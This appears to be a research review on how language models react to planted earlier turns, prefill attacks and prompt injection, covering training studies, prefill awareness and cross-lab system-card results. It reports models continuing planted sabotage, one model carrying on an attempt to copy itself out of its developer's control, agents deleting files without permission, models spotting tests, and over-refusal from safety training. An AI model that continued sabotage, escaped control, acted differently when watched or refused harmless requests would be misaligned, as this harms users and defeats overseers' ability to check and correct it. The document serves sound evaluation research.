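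The benefit also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In the training data, it always came before the question. With suggestions of similar strength, the activation-matching method removed 82% of Llama's tendency to follow wrong suggestions when they came before the answer options, but only 17% when they came after. The models also improved less on kinds of hint absent from training, including a planted earlier answer and wrong examples. BCT barely changed how often Llama followed these hints.

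Gupta and colleagues then kept the BCT method but changed its training examples. Placing the suggestions in several positions changed where the training worked. Making the target answers depend on whether the suggestion was right mostly weakened the effect instead of teaching the model to tell good suggestions from bad, which an agent has to do constantly. Varying the positions seems to be an easy way to improve the data, but adding cases where the context is right may not be enough by itself to teach that distinction.

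### Character training and a turn from another model

Character training is meant to give an assistant stable traits that don't depend on a system prompt. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on 11 personas, including a sarcastic one and a deeply caring one. They first used DPO to train each model to prefer answers from a larger model playing the persona. They then had the trained model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and hold 2,000 conversations with itself, and used SFT to train it on these texts.

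In a test called a prefill attack, the original model answered a question without the persona. The user then asked to hear more, and the trained model had to reply, in effect inheriting a one-turn history. A classifier tried to identify the persona from the new reply, with a score of 1 meaning perfect identification.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
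| DPO, then SFT on self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The gains are large, but the new data came with an extra stage of training. Running the same amount of SFT on more of the larger model's answers would show whether it matters that the trained model wrote the new texts itself. The full training also helped the models keep their personas when users told them to drop any role-play. Whether this is desirable depends on the persona. A sarcastic assistant, for example, should presumably stop joking when a user asks it to.

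### Single replies or whole conversations

Most safety examples contain a single request and reply, while an agent acts after many turns. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which reads images and text, on single-turn and multi-turn examples. The test conversations had up to ten turns, and harmful intent could emerge gradually. Before this training, the model's safety score was 12.6%.

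| Training examples | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| Multi-turn | 41.6% | 55.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model less safe in conversation when the examples were single-turn and considerably safer when they were multi-turn. The full multi-turn version also used attacks that adapted to the model and a reward that took account of its worst reply. Removing either one lowered the score only to 51.1%, so neither accounts for most of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn training.

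The comparison still gives multi-turn data two advantages. A conversation of about six turns gives the model more replies to learn from than a single exchange, and the researchers built the training and test conversations in similar ways. The result supports training on long conversations, but it doesn't show whether adding bad earlier turns would help a model recover from its own mistakes, because for SFT the researchers kept only conversations in which every reply was safe.

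Ma and colleagues varied the share of harmful conversations in the training data while keeping their method fixed. The method uses reinforcement learning to train the model to state whether it will comply or refuse before it replies. A larger harmful share made the model more resistant to attacks written by people, but it also caused many more unnecessary refusals and made answers worse. A larger harmless share reduced unnecessary refusals only slightly. Even with equal shares, the version that rewarded only the stated decision raised refusals on one set of harmless requests from 30.0% to 54.4% on Llama 3.1 8B.

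### Which comparisons isolate the data

No one seems to have cleanly tested how the data mixture affects a model's response to inherited action histories, the pressure that most resembles an agent taking over a job. Researchers could do this by fine-tuning copies of a model on the same number of agent records, varying only the share in which the agent corrects an earlier mistake. They would then need to test each copy on both histories it should abandon and histories it should continue.

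Ackerman and Panickssery looked at the effect of invented speaker labels under many-shot pressure, but did not separately vary the number of bad turns in the training examples. Gautam and colleagues compared methods on one dataset, so their prefill result can't show which features of the examples mattered.

| Kind of example added | Pressure tested | Change measured | Method held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
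| Pairs preferring six rounds of history over all of it, instead of one over six (Wan and colleagues) | Agent's own history | Average score of 72.5 instead of 70.3 | Yes |
| Same answers with contradictory prompts (Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh) | Instructions about length | Larger average shift, weaker instruction following | Yes |
| Model's own answers instead of an older model's (Irpan and colleagues) | User's wrong guess | Resistance of 89.2% instead of 81.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, apart from tuning |
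| Refusals after a prefill (Gautam and colleagues) | Prefilled text | Extra compliance from prefills fell to zero with BCT | No comparison of datasets |
| Targets that depend on whether a hint is right (Gupta and colleagues) | Right and wrong hints | Mostly weaker resistance, no better selectivity | Yes |
| Self-written texts about character (Maiya and colleagues) | One turn from another model | Persona score rose by 0.11 to 0.20 | No, extra SFT stage |
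| Multi-turn instead of single-turn dialogues (Hu and colleagues) | Harmful conversations | Safety of 41.6% instead of 21.8% after SFT | Yes, but amount of text may differ |
| More harmful conversations (Ma and colleagues) | Harmful conversations | More resistance, many more unnecessary refusals | Yes |

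## Do models notice that earlier turns were not their own, and does noticing help?

Post-training gives a model a recognizable way of writing and acting, so a model might be able to tell that it did not write some of its earlier turns, an ability researchers call prefill awareness. It might then give those turns less weight, which would protect it from a planted history without any training on bad histories. Some recent models can detect text they did not write when asked about it, but they almost never mention it unprompted, and there is little evidence that detecting it is why they resist.

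### How post-trained models respond to their own writing

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for recognition in a model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. They had Llama 3.1 70B read answers to the same 20 questions from itself and four other models. The instruction-tuned version was clearly more certain when reading its own answers, especially when they stood in the assistant's turn. The base version was about equally uncertain whichever model had written the text. When five tuned models read one another's answers, each had its lowest entropy on its own, so Llama's answers were not simply easier to predict. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and strongest at around 70 billion.

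The same study tracked the effect through the training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The base model showed no difference. After SFT, the model was more certain about its own text only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. DPO extended this to text in a user's turn or without chat formatting, and RLVR widened the gap further. But in the closely related Olmo model that Camassa and Shiller tested, resistance was still weak after SFT and did not improve with RLVR. This is some evidence against the idea that recognition drives resistance, although one-word replies such as "EU" have very little style to recognize.

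Part of the internal mechanism involves surprise. Let $S$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the token it has just read, and let $H$ and $H'$ be its entropy before and after reading it. G. and Lindsey found roughly

$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

A token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what follows. The slope $a$ of this relationship was similar in the base and tuned models, but $\beta$ was strongly negative only in the chat format, where the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Some directions in the model's activations also track surprise. Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, so the signal has a causal effect. We can't infer from the signal which answer the model will move towards, and an uncertain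 model may still continue the pattern.

The model seems to recognize its assistant character more than its authorship. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked the tuned Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 85% to 88% for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. But it was about as confident that it had written the base model's summaries, and gave only 5% for those it had written as a pirate. An agent could therefore easily mistake a similar assistant's work for its own.

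### Detection when someone asks

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested eight models, none of which is still current. They started with 1,527 everyday choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option. This text was either unfinished reasoning, the first 25 or so words of the answer, or a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. After the model responded, they asked it whether any of its earlier content had been inserted and allowed only a fixed short answer, without reasoning.

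Raw accuracy can mislead in such tests. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), for example, each text came from one of ten models, so a model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P[\text{"not me"} \mid \text{planted text}] + P[\text{"me"} \mid \text{own text}]\right)$$

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 34% of the planted reasoning, 35% of the planted openings and 9% of the planted earlier replies. It raised no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the planted reasoning and 66% of the openings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing. DeepSeek V3 flagged nothing even when the planted text was in pirate dialect.

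These rates are for planted text that the tested model had written on request, which makes it harder to spot. When another model rephrased the text, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose almost fivefold. Detection also depends heavily on how the model is asked. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy rose from 72% to 96% on planted reasoning, and from near chance to about 70% on complete planted replies, which most resemble an inherited history.

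The wording of the question had equally large and less predictable effects when models judged real agent work. Wang and colleagues showed models complete records of coding tasks, some their own and some from other companies' models, and asked in four different ways who had written them. The table gives the models' balanced accuracy.

| Model | No hint of insertion | Asks whether text was inserted | Mentions prefill attacks, invites reasoning | Explains prefill attacks and their signs |
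|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.7% | 80.0% | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 54.3% | 78.0% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 81.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.2% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 58.2% |

A different wording would change which model looks most aware. The ranking also changed on ordinary chats, where GPT-5.2 reached 74.0% and Opus 4.5 stayed near chance.

Some of the correct answers also had little to do with recognizing a style. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a coding record as their own if it ended in success. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." The test software had also left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages, which Opus 4.5 cited as evidence. Leaving the tags in shifted Opus 4.5's answers on chat logs by 24 percentage points. The evidence supports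 the claim that some models can detect planted text, but the detection rate depends on the question and dataset as much as on the model.

### Detection when nobody asks

Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations, replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, and gave them to 14 models. When asked to rate how likely it was that the turn had been replaced, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a replaced turn a higher rating than an original one about 80% of the time. Opus 4.6 hadn't written the original turns either, so this result measures how well it detects a turn that doesn't fit the conversation. When an agent is at work, nobody asks it who wrote its earlier turns. When the researchers left out that question and just asked the models to continue helping, every model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of its replies.

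The gap remained even when the replacement turn had nothing to do with the conversation. In one conversation about a person who denied the Holocaust, the planted turn was an apology for knowing nothing about a piece of software. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 out of 100. When told to continue, it returned to the original subject and didn't mention the planted turn.

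An experiment on Llama 3.1 70B suggests why detection might depend on the question. G. and Lindsey told the model that it would have to judge whether someone had prefilled its reply. They then gave it an open request, such as to think of a food, and prefilled an answer about haggis. Next, they replaced the model's stored internal values for the request with those from a request that asked about haggis. In the five topics where the model reliably detected prefills, its probability of reporting one had been between 56% and 99%. After the swap, it was below 1% in four topics and 16% in the fifth. The swap still worked when they made it just before the model began to analyse its answer, so the model apparently compares the request with the reply only when it has to judge whether the reply was prefilled.

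This comparison also does not use the surprise signal. Adding only the part of the change along the directions for surprise and entropy did not alter the verdict, while adding the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. A model's entropy can thus change in response to text it did not write without the model reporting that the text is foreign, and the model can use a separate mechanism to report this when asked. The evidence is from one model and a handful of prompts.

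In its sabotage continuation test, UK AISI found low prefill awareness in all four Claude models. In an earlier test of the same kind, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of 500 AI-written records of agents misbehaving, but Wang and colleagues had asked it directly whether the records were its own. They also couldn't measure how often it wrongly disowned its own records, because it is hard to get a model to produce such records itself. Opus 4.5 may therefore disown any misconduct, including its own.

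### Does detection cause resistance?

Across the eight models in the preference test, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Opus 4.5 went along with about four-fifths of the planted openings it flagged. With planted reasoning, its figures suggest a link, implying that it resisted in about two-thirds of the cases it flagged and in fewer than two-fifths of the others. But some of this link may exist because resisting made the tampering easier to detect, since the question about tampering came after the answer. A model that abandons the planted argument contradicts it in the same reply, and can then cite the contradiction as a sign of tampering. Opus 4.5 did so in one case where the planted reasoning favoured saltwater and the answer was freshwater.

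Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the text. Rephrasing the planted text in another model's style made the Claude models much more likely to flag it but had almost no consistent effect on resistance. Whether the text argued against the model's usual preference strongly affected resistance in all eight models. This resembles the resistance that comes from a strong prior, as when Opus 4.6 followed instructions that agreed with its trained values.

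The difference between resisting planted reasoning and detecting it is clearer on questions about ethics and power-seeking. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the time on these questions, compared with 49% on everyday choices, but its balanced detection accuracy was lower, at 53% compared with 67%. It usually blamed the question or itself. For example, after a planted reply had condemned waking a niece for school, it wrote that its first response "was overthinking it to an absurd degree".

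Two further experiments hint that awareness could help. In the first, the planted text imitated samples of Opus 4.5's own answers, and detection fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for openings and earlier replies. Resistance fell by less, and the imitations may simply have been more persuasive. In the second, a warning in the system prompt that some content might be inserted raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points and detection by 24 to 28. But the warning included an instruction not to be steered by such content, so the model may have resisted more because it was following that instruction. The warning also made Opus 4.5 depart from its own position more often when the earlier replies were genuine, raising the rate from 1% to 12%.

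The closest thing to a causal test is *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026). The researchers prefilled harmful answers in ten open models and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed the answer as intended 25.3% of the time on average. The researchers then used SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning to train nine of the models to claim their genuine answers and disown the prefilled ones. In all six models with at least 8 billion parameters, training widened the gap between how often they claimed genuine answers and how often they claimed prefilled ones. But prefills then succeeded more often on most models, by up to 28.6 percentage points on Gemma 3 27B.

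This does not prove that awareness is harmful. The training rewarded only the later answer about intent, never a refusal to continue. The trained models were compared with models that had not received it, and other fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. What the models learned did not carry over to the question of whether anyone had tampered with their response. The original ability seems to rest largely on refusal, because removing the internal direction that produces refusals brought the gap close to zero in all six models tested. A model that disowns a harmful answer may therefore be judging its content rather than its source.

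### What a planted history can measure

An agent that stops a planted course of sabotage because the log doesn't read like its own work passes the test. But the same agent could delete the wrong files at step 12 of a real task and find nothing foreign in the log at step 13, because its own mistakes are written in its own style. The entropy results suggest that such text tends to make the agent more certain of what comes next. Wang and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 generally carried on once it believed it had begun an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic described this as the model deferring too much to a past instance of itself.

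Scores on planted misconduct are therefore ambiguous. In the test with 500 records, GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. Newer models may be more inclined to return to good conduct or better at recognizing misconduct, and either would also help with an agent's own errors. But the difference could also come from being better at recognizing planted text or tests, which would not help with those errors.

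Prefill awareness probably distorts results only modestly at present, because models rarely mention that earlier turns were not their own, and detection is only loosely correlated with resistance. It gives little reason to discount the low sabotage rates that UK AISI measured, where a more serious problem is that models may suspect they are being tested. But a model could act on a suspicion of prefilling that it never writes down, and a small change in the prompt can raise both detection and resistance.

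Researchers can reduce the problem by matching planted turns to the tested model's style and checking the raw input for stray formatting. To check for it directly, they could run an agent many times on the same tasks, keep the runs in which it made mistakes, and have it continue both from those logs and from another model's logs containing the same mistakes. If the agent corrected the other model's mistakes more often than its own, tests with planted turns would overstate its ability to recover. Menon and colleagues came close to this check when they gave an agent its own history with a different goal, but the actions in that history had been correct when the agent took them.

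## What can and cannot be learned by comparing models from different labs?

People who build agents mostly choose among finished models from different companies, so they would benefit from knowing whose training best protects a model from being steered by its own context. Developers publish some relevant results, but the models differ in so many ways that readers can seldom tell what caused a gap between two models' scores. Sometimes they can't even tell from the scores which model is more resistant.

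### What Anthropic reports about planted turns

A system card is a report that a developer publishes when it releases a new model, describing the model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 runs behind extra classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous subjects. Most of the alignment tests used Mythos 5.

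In the main behavioural test, an investigator model probes the tested model in about 2,900 simulated sessions, and a judge model scores each session from 1 to 10 on several dozen measures. One measure, full-turn prefill susceptibility, applies when the investigator has inserted complete harmful turns written as if by the tested model. A higher score means the tested model behaved worse after those turns. Because the inserted turns are complete, the test is more like giving a model a history it didn't write than asking it to finish a partly written reply.

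The card reports that Mythos 5 was more vulnerable on this measure than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but about as vulnerable as the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic plots the scores without printing the values, and advises using them mainly to compare models because they depend on which scenarios the test includes.

The same card contains results from UK AISI's sabotage test, where the rise is much clearer. Mythos 5 actively continued planted sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview's rate was 7% in the Institute's earlier study, but the Institute had since adopted new methods to make its scenarios more realistic. Comparing Mythos 5's 14% with that 7% would suggest that the rate had doubled, but only the comparison within the new run is sound, and it suggests a sevenfold increase. Even that run tested a pre-release version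 of Mythos 5 against released versions of the other models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published three weeks later, reports that the model was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 to planted turns, harmful system prompts and system prompts that asked it to deceive users. Anthropic adds that such behaviour remained rare and comparable to that of other Claude models from the past year.

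Anthropic says the results in the two cards can't be compared, because it switched to a different investigator model between them. It is therefore uncertain whether Sonnet 5 is worse than Mythos 5, even if Mythos 5 is level with Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 is worse than Sonnet 4.6. That order might still hold, because the two investigators used for the first card never produced significant results in opposite directions. But extending this pattern to a third investigator is only a guess, and the investigator matters a great deal on this measure because it writes the planted turns.

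Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model so far on the behavioural test, and the least willing to cooperate with misuse. The later Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 overall, but above Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Overall scores like these are a poor guide to how a model handles its apparent history, because Mythos 5 roughly matched Opus 4.8 overall but did worse after planted turns.

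### Recipes that change many things at once

Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that an agent reads, far better than Sonnet 4.6. In tests of agents using a web browser, without extra safeguards and with reasoning on, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5's results were also mixed. It had the lowest rate of successful injections that Anthropic had seen on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but it continued sabotage more often than its predecessors. So a model's good result on injected commands doesn't predict a good result on planted turns.

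Stronger training on system-prompt priority could explain Sonnet 5's results. It would teach the model to ignore commands on web pages, and might also make it more obedient to harmful system prompts. Anthropic staff who tried the model before release did complain that it followed some instructions too literally and was too quick to suspect prompt injection. But Anthropic discloses too little about the training to confirm this explanation. In the model's card, it says only that post-training aimed to align the model with Claude's constitution, its published account of the values it wants Claude to have. New safety data or different preference data might have had the same effects.

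Anthropic may know more about why Mythos 5 became more vulnerable. It gave Mythos Preview access to internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the card. The published review lists prefill susceptibility among Mythos 5's regressions. It says staff had expected some of the regressions as side effects of decisions that improved the model in other ways, but it does not identify those regressions or decisions.

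This problem is worse when comparing models from different companies, because their base models also differ. Adding models from more companies doesn't help much if each was trained with its own undisclosed method.

### Reasoning settings and outside safeguards

Reasoning mode can change a ranking even when the weights stay the same. The table gives the share of prompt-injection attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards.

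| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Sonnet 5, reasoning off | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |
| Mythos 5, reasoning on | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Reasoning more than halved the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. With reasoning on, Mythos 5 was slightly more resistant in the browser than Opus 4.8 with reasoning, but much less resistant than Opus 4.8 without it. Researchers who compare each company's model at its default setting could therefore easily mistake a difference in settings for a difference in training.

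Some companies also hide their models' raw reasoning, which limits what outsiders can measure. For example, Struppek and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reasoning contained harmful material, which outsiders can't check when the reasoning is hidden.

Safeguards outside the model can have a larger effect than its training. In the browser tests, Anthropic's existing safeguards cut the attack success rate against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to 6.5%, and an updated set cut it to zero. Anyone testing the finished product with the updated safeguards would conclude that the model itself resists these attacks completely.

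It may be unclear which model answered a request to Fable 5, because the product can pass the request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier detects a sensitive subject. Anthropic ran about 440 sessions to try to get Fable 5 to help with misuse, and requests fell back to Opus in more than half of them. Fable 5 did well in these tests, but its score measures the classifiers and both models together. The fallback can also make the product more vulnerable. When Anthropic later tested Fable 5.1 in the browser, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were on the fallback model.

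### A closed interface is not a trained resistance

From Claude Opus 4.6 onwards, outside users generally can't prefill the beginning of Claude's reply. Newer Claude models also come with a check that any reasoning a developer sends back is unaltered. These restrictions protect against people who would misuse a prefill, but we can't learn from them how the model would behave if it received one.

Open-weight models accept any prefill, so the high attack success rates that Struppek and colleagues found for them don't show that closed models are better trained. A fair comparison would give closed models the same prefills, which only their developers and a few testers with special access can do.

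The effects of planted earlier turns are easier to compare across companies, because developers still need to send whole conversations back to the model. Camassa and Shiller could test Claude Opus 4.6 this way alongside open models. The restrictions also do little to protect an agent from its own earlier mistakes, which reach the model through the ordinary conversation history.

Access to token probabilities is also unequal. Anthropic gave UK AISI non-public access to the probabilities that Claude assigns to certain tokens, and UK AISI's more realistic test relied on them. Without such probabilities, outsiders also can't properly measure the slope of Claude's response to many-shot pressure.

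### Different ways of counting

Changing how successful attacks are counted can create or remove a gap between models. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate was 0.1% for Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 when the attacker had one attempt. After 100 attempts, the rates were 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6%, respectively.

Studies that report different units can appear to disagree when they agree, because two measures of the same runs can move in opposite directions. Anthropic gave an attacker 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Adding safeguards to Mythos 5 lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of scenarios with at least one success from 8 to 11. Neither change is meaningful, because a single lucky attempt is enough to count a scenario as broken.

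The sampling temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, also affects the measured instruction-following rate. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to "USA", the answer it was told to give, and 60% to "EU", the answer in its history. At temperature 0 it always picks "EU" because that is likelier, so the rate is zero, while at temperature 1 the rate would be about 40%. Camassa and Shiller used temperature 0 for their main results and found that the effect of switching to 1 varied greatly between models. UK AISI used temperature 1.

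The source of a planted history also matters. Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and cut them off just before that point. Other models then continued the sessions for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than Opus 4.8. In earlier experiments like this one, Anthropic found that models acted destructively more often when they continued their own sessions. It attributes this to selection, since each session was chosen because that model had misbehaved in it. Anthropic therefore averaged over sessions from several models.

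A comparison between companies can mislead if every history comes from one company's model. That company's models may look worse simply because the test consists of situations they handle poorly. Selecting histories this way could also make an agent seem unusually likely to stick with its own mistakes when it is just weak at the same points as before.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

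In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all since replaced. Both companies relaxed some safeguards external to the models, which avoided part of the problem with classifiers. The other problems remained, and OpenAI is unusually open about them.

The Claude models were the best at resisting users who tried to talk them out of a system instruction, slightly ahead of o3. But human testers had found the users' messages by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. Messages that exploit one model's weaknesses may not exploit another's, so this design probably favoured Claude.

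Differences in chat format also complicated the comparison. OpenAI's models accept a developer message as well as a system message, and the Claude models had no equivalent, so OpenAI left developer messages out to make the comparison more direct. In a test where a maths tutor must not give away answers, o3 scored above 0.98 with a developer message, and GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75. Either choice is defensible. Leaving the message out gave every model the same kind of input but kept OpenAI's models from using a format that helped them. Including it would have compared the models as developers actually use them.

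Surprisingly, Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin in the tutor test. Sonnet 4 and o3, the other top performer, had different weaknesses, which a single "instruction hierarchy" score would hide. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority but more readily accepted that its rules had changed during the conversation, while o3 tended to do the reverse.

On a set of jailbreak prompts, the automatic judge gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from the judge's mistakes. The judge often marked a reply as harmful when the model had steered the request towards something acceptable instead of refusing outright, and the Claude models did this more often. The Claude models also largely withstood the many-shot prompts in this set, one of the few public signs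 that later Claude models handle such attacks better than Claude 2.0 did.

A response can be correctly counted as a failure and still be good behaviour. One system prompt required the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a medical emergency. Every model gave plain advice instead of a poem, which broke the instruction but was obviously right.

Anthropic's half of the exercise used different tests, often long simulated conversations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that o3 was better aligned than Claude in those tests. In OpenAI's tests, Claude did slightly better than o3 on system instructions and slightly worse on jailbreaks. The tests measure different things, so these results don't contradict one another, but they make an overall ranking of the two companies look fairly arbitrary.

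A newer comparison solves some of these problems. It uses Petri, an open-source version of Anthropic's behavioural test that the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains. Meridian and UK AISI ran the same 173 scenarios on models from several companies, using investigator models from Anthropic and OpenAI and judge models from those two companies and Google. Averaging the judges' scores should reduce any bias towards a judge's own company. Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best result on nearly all of the six measures Anthropic reports. But none of the six isolates behaviour after planted turns, so even the best-designed comparison between companies can't yet show which of them trains models to abandon a bad course of action.

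### Models that recognize tests

Differences between models are harder to interpret when some models suspect they are being tested more often than others. Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 6% of its sessions, significantly more than earlier models did. In one scenario with planted turns from a rogue AI, it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was "obviously a scenario designed to test" whether it would keep complying.

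Models also seem to be getting better at telling real transcripts from synthetic imitations. UK AISI showed models pairs containing one of each and asked which was which. Opus 4.7 was right 60% of the time, Mythos Preview 72%, Opus 4.8 78% and Mythos 5 84%. A newer model could therefore score better on a sabotage test by recognizing the test, without being any safer. This can't explain why Mythos 5 continued sabotage most often, since it was also the best at spotting imitations. If it did behave better when it suspected a test, its true rate of continuing sabotage would be higher than the measured 14%.

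Prefill awareness, which Wang and colleagues measured, also varies between models and could distort a ranking in a similar way.

### One model with several ranks

Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models from eight companies on identical conversations, which avoided many of these problems. Their results still don't give GPT-5.2 a single rank. The table compares its results without reasoning with those of Llama 3.3 70B.

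| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-output, average instruction-following rate | 10% | 99% | 8th |
| Task-based, average instruction-following rate | 57% | 70% | Joint 4th |
| Task-based, planted turns before the rate falls to 50% or lower | 43 | 22 | 1st |

A reader might conclude from the first row that OpenAI's training barely protects a model from its own apparent replies, and from the last row that it protects a model better than any other company's training does. Camassa and Shiller describe the overall order as broadly the same in both groups of conditions, which may be fair for the list as a whole but isn't true of GPT-5.2.

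In the second and third rows, GPT-5.2 holds out longest but has a lower average than Llama because their curves have different shapes. GPT-5.2 stayed above 50% at the first ten of the twelve history lengths, but with an overall average of 57%, it can't have averaged more than about 68% over those ten. Llama stayed above 50% at only the first eight lengths. Since its overall average was 70%, it must have averaged around 80% or more over those eight, unless it recovered later. So Llama starts much higher and then falls, while GPT-5.2 stays not far above 50% for a long time.

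A long plateau of this kind can arise when a model follows some instructions almost regardless of history length and rarely follows others. Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.2, whose results on the two conditions about liking or disliking helpfulness differ by 48 points. If so, the 43-turn figure would not describe how the model handles any one instruction.

The fixed-output figure is itself uncertain, because the paper gives both 10% and 17% for it. The higher figure would move GPT-5.2 from eighth place to sixth. With reasoning on, it would be third on fixed outputs and first on tasks. (The text also assigns the 43-turn figure to the reasoning version in one place, though the paper's tables give it to the version without reasoning.)

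Someone choosing a model for an agent would need to know which row most resembles the agent's work. Researchers studying training can conclude even less, because the rows don't show how OpenAI or Meta trained their models.

### Comparisons that carry more weight

Comparisons between companies are most useful for ruling out simple explanations, such as the idea that general capability makes a model resistant. That explanation fails on fixed outputs, where benchmark scores did not predict the results. On tasks, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, which corresponds to about 30% of the variation and narrowly missed statistical significance. Capability may help with tasks, but it isn't sufficient.

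Comparisons within one model are better evidence about what causes resistance than comparisons between labs. Researchers can compare checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, as with Olmo, run the same weights with reasoning on and off, as with Hermes-4, or test a model before and after training on a single added dataset. All three methods let them keep the chat format, the prompts and the judge the same.

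Each of these comparisons covers only one model, usually a small or open one. Developers could run them on their strongest models, using versions they already have. Anthropic tests snapshots of its models throughout post-training. If it published the planted-turn score for successive snapshots of Mythos 5, using the same investigator and judge each time, outsiders could see when the vulnerability appeared. Anthropic also keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. Giving a helpful-only model and the released model the same harmless planted turns, such as fifty replies of "EU", would show whether that safety training affects copying in general or only the copying of harmful behaviour.
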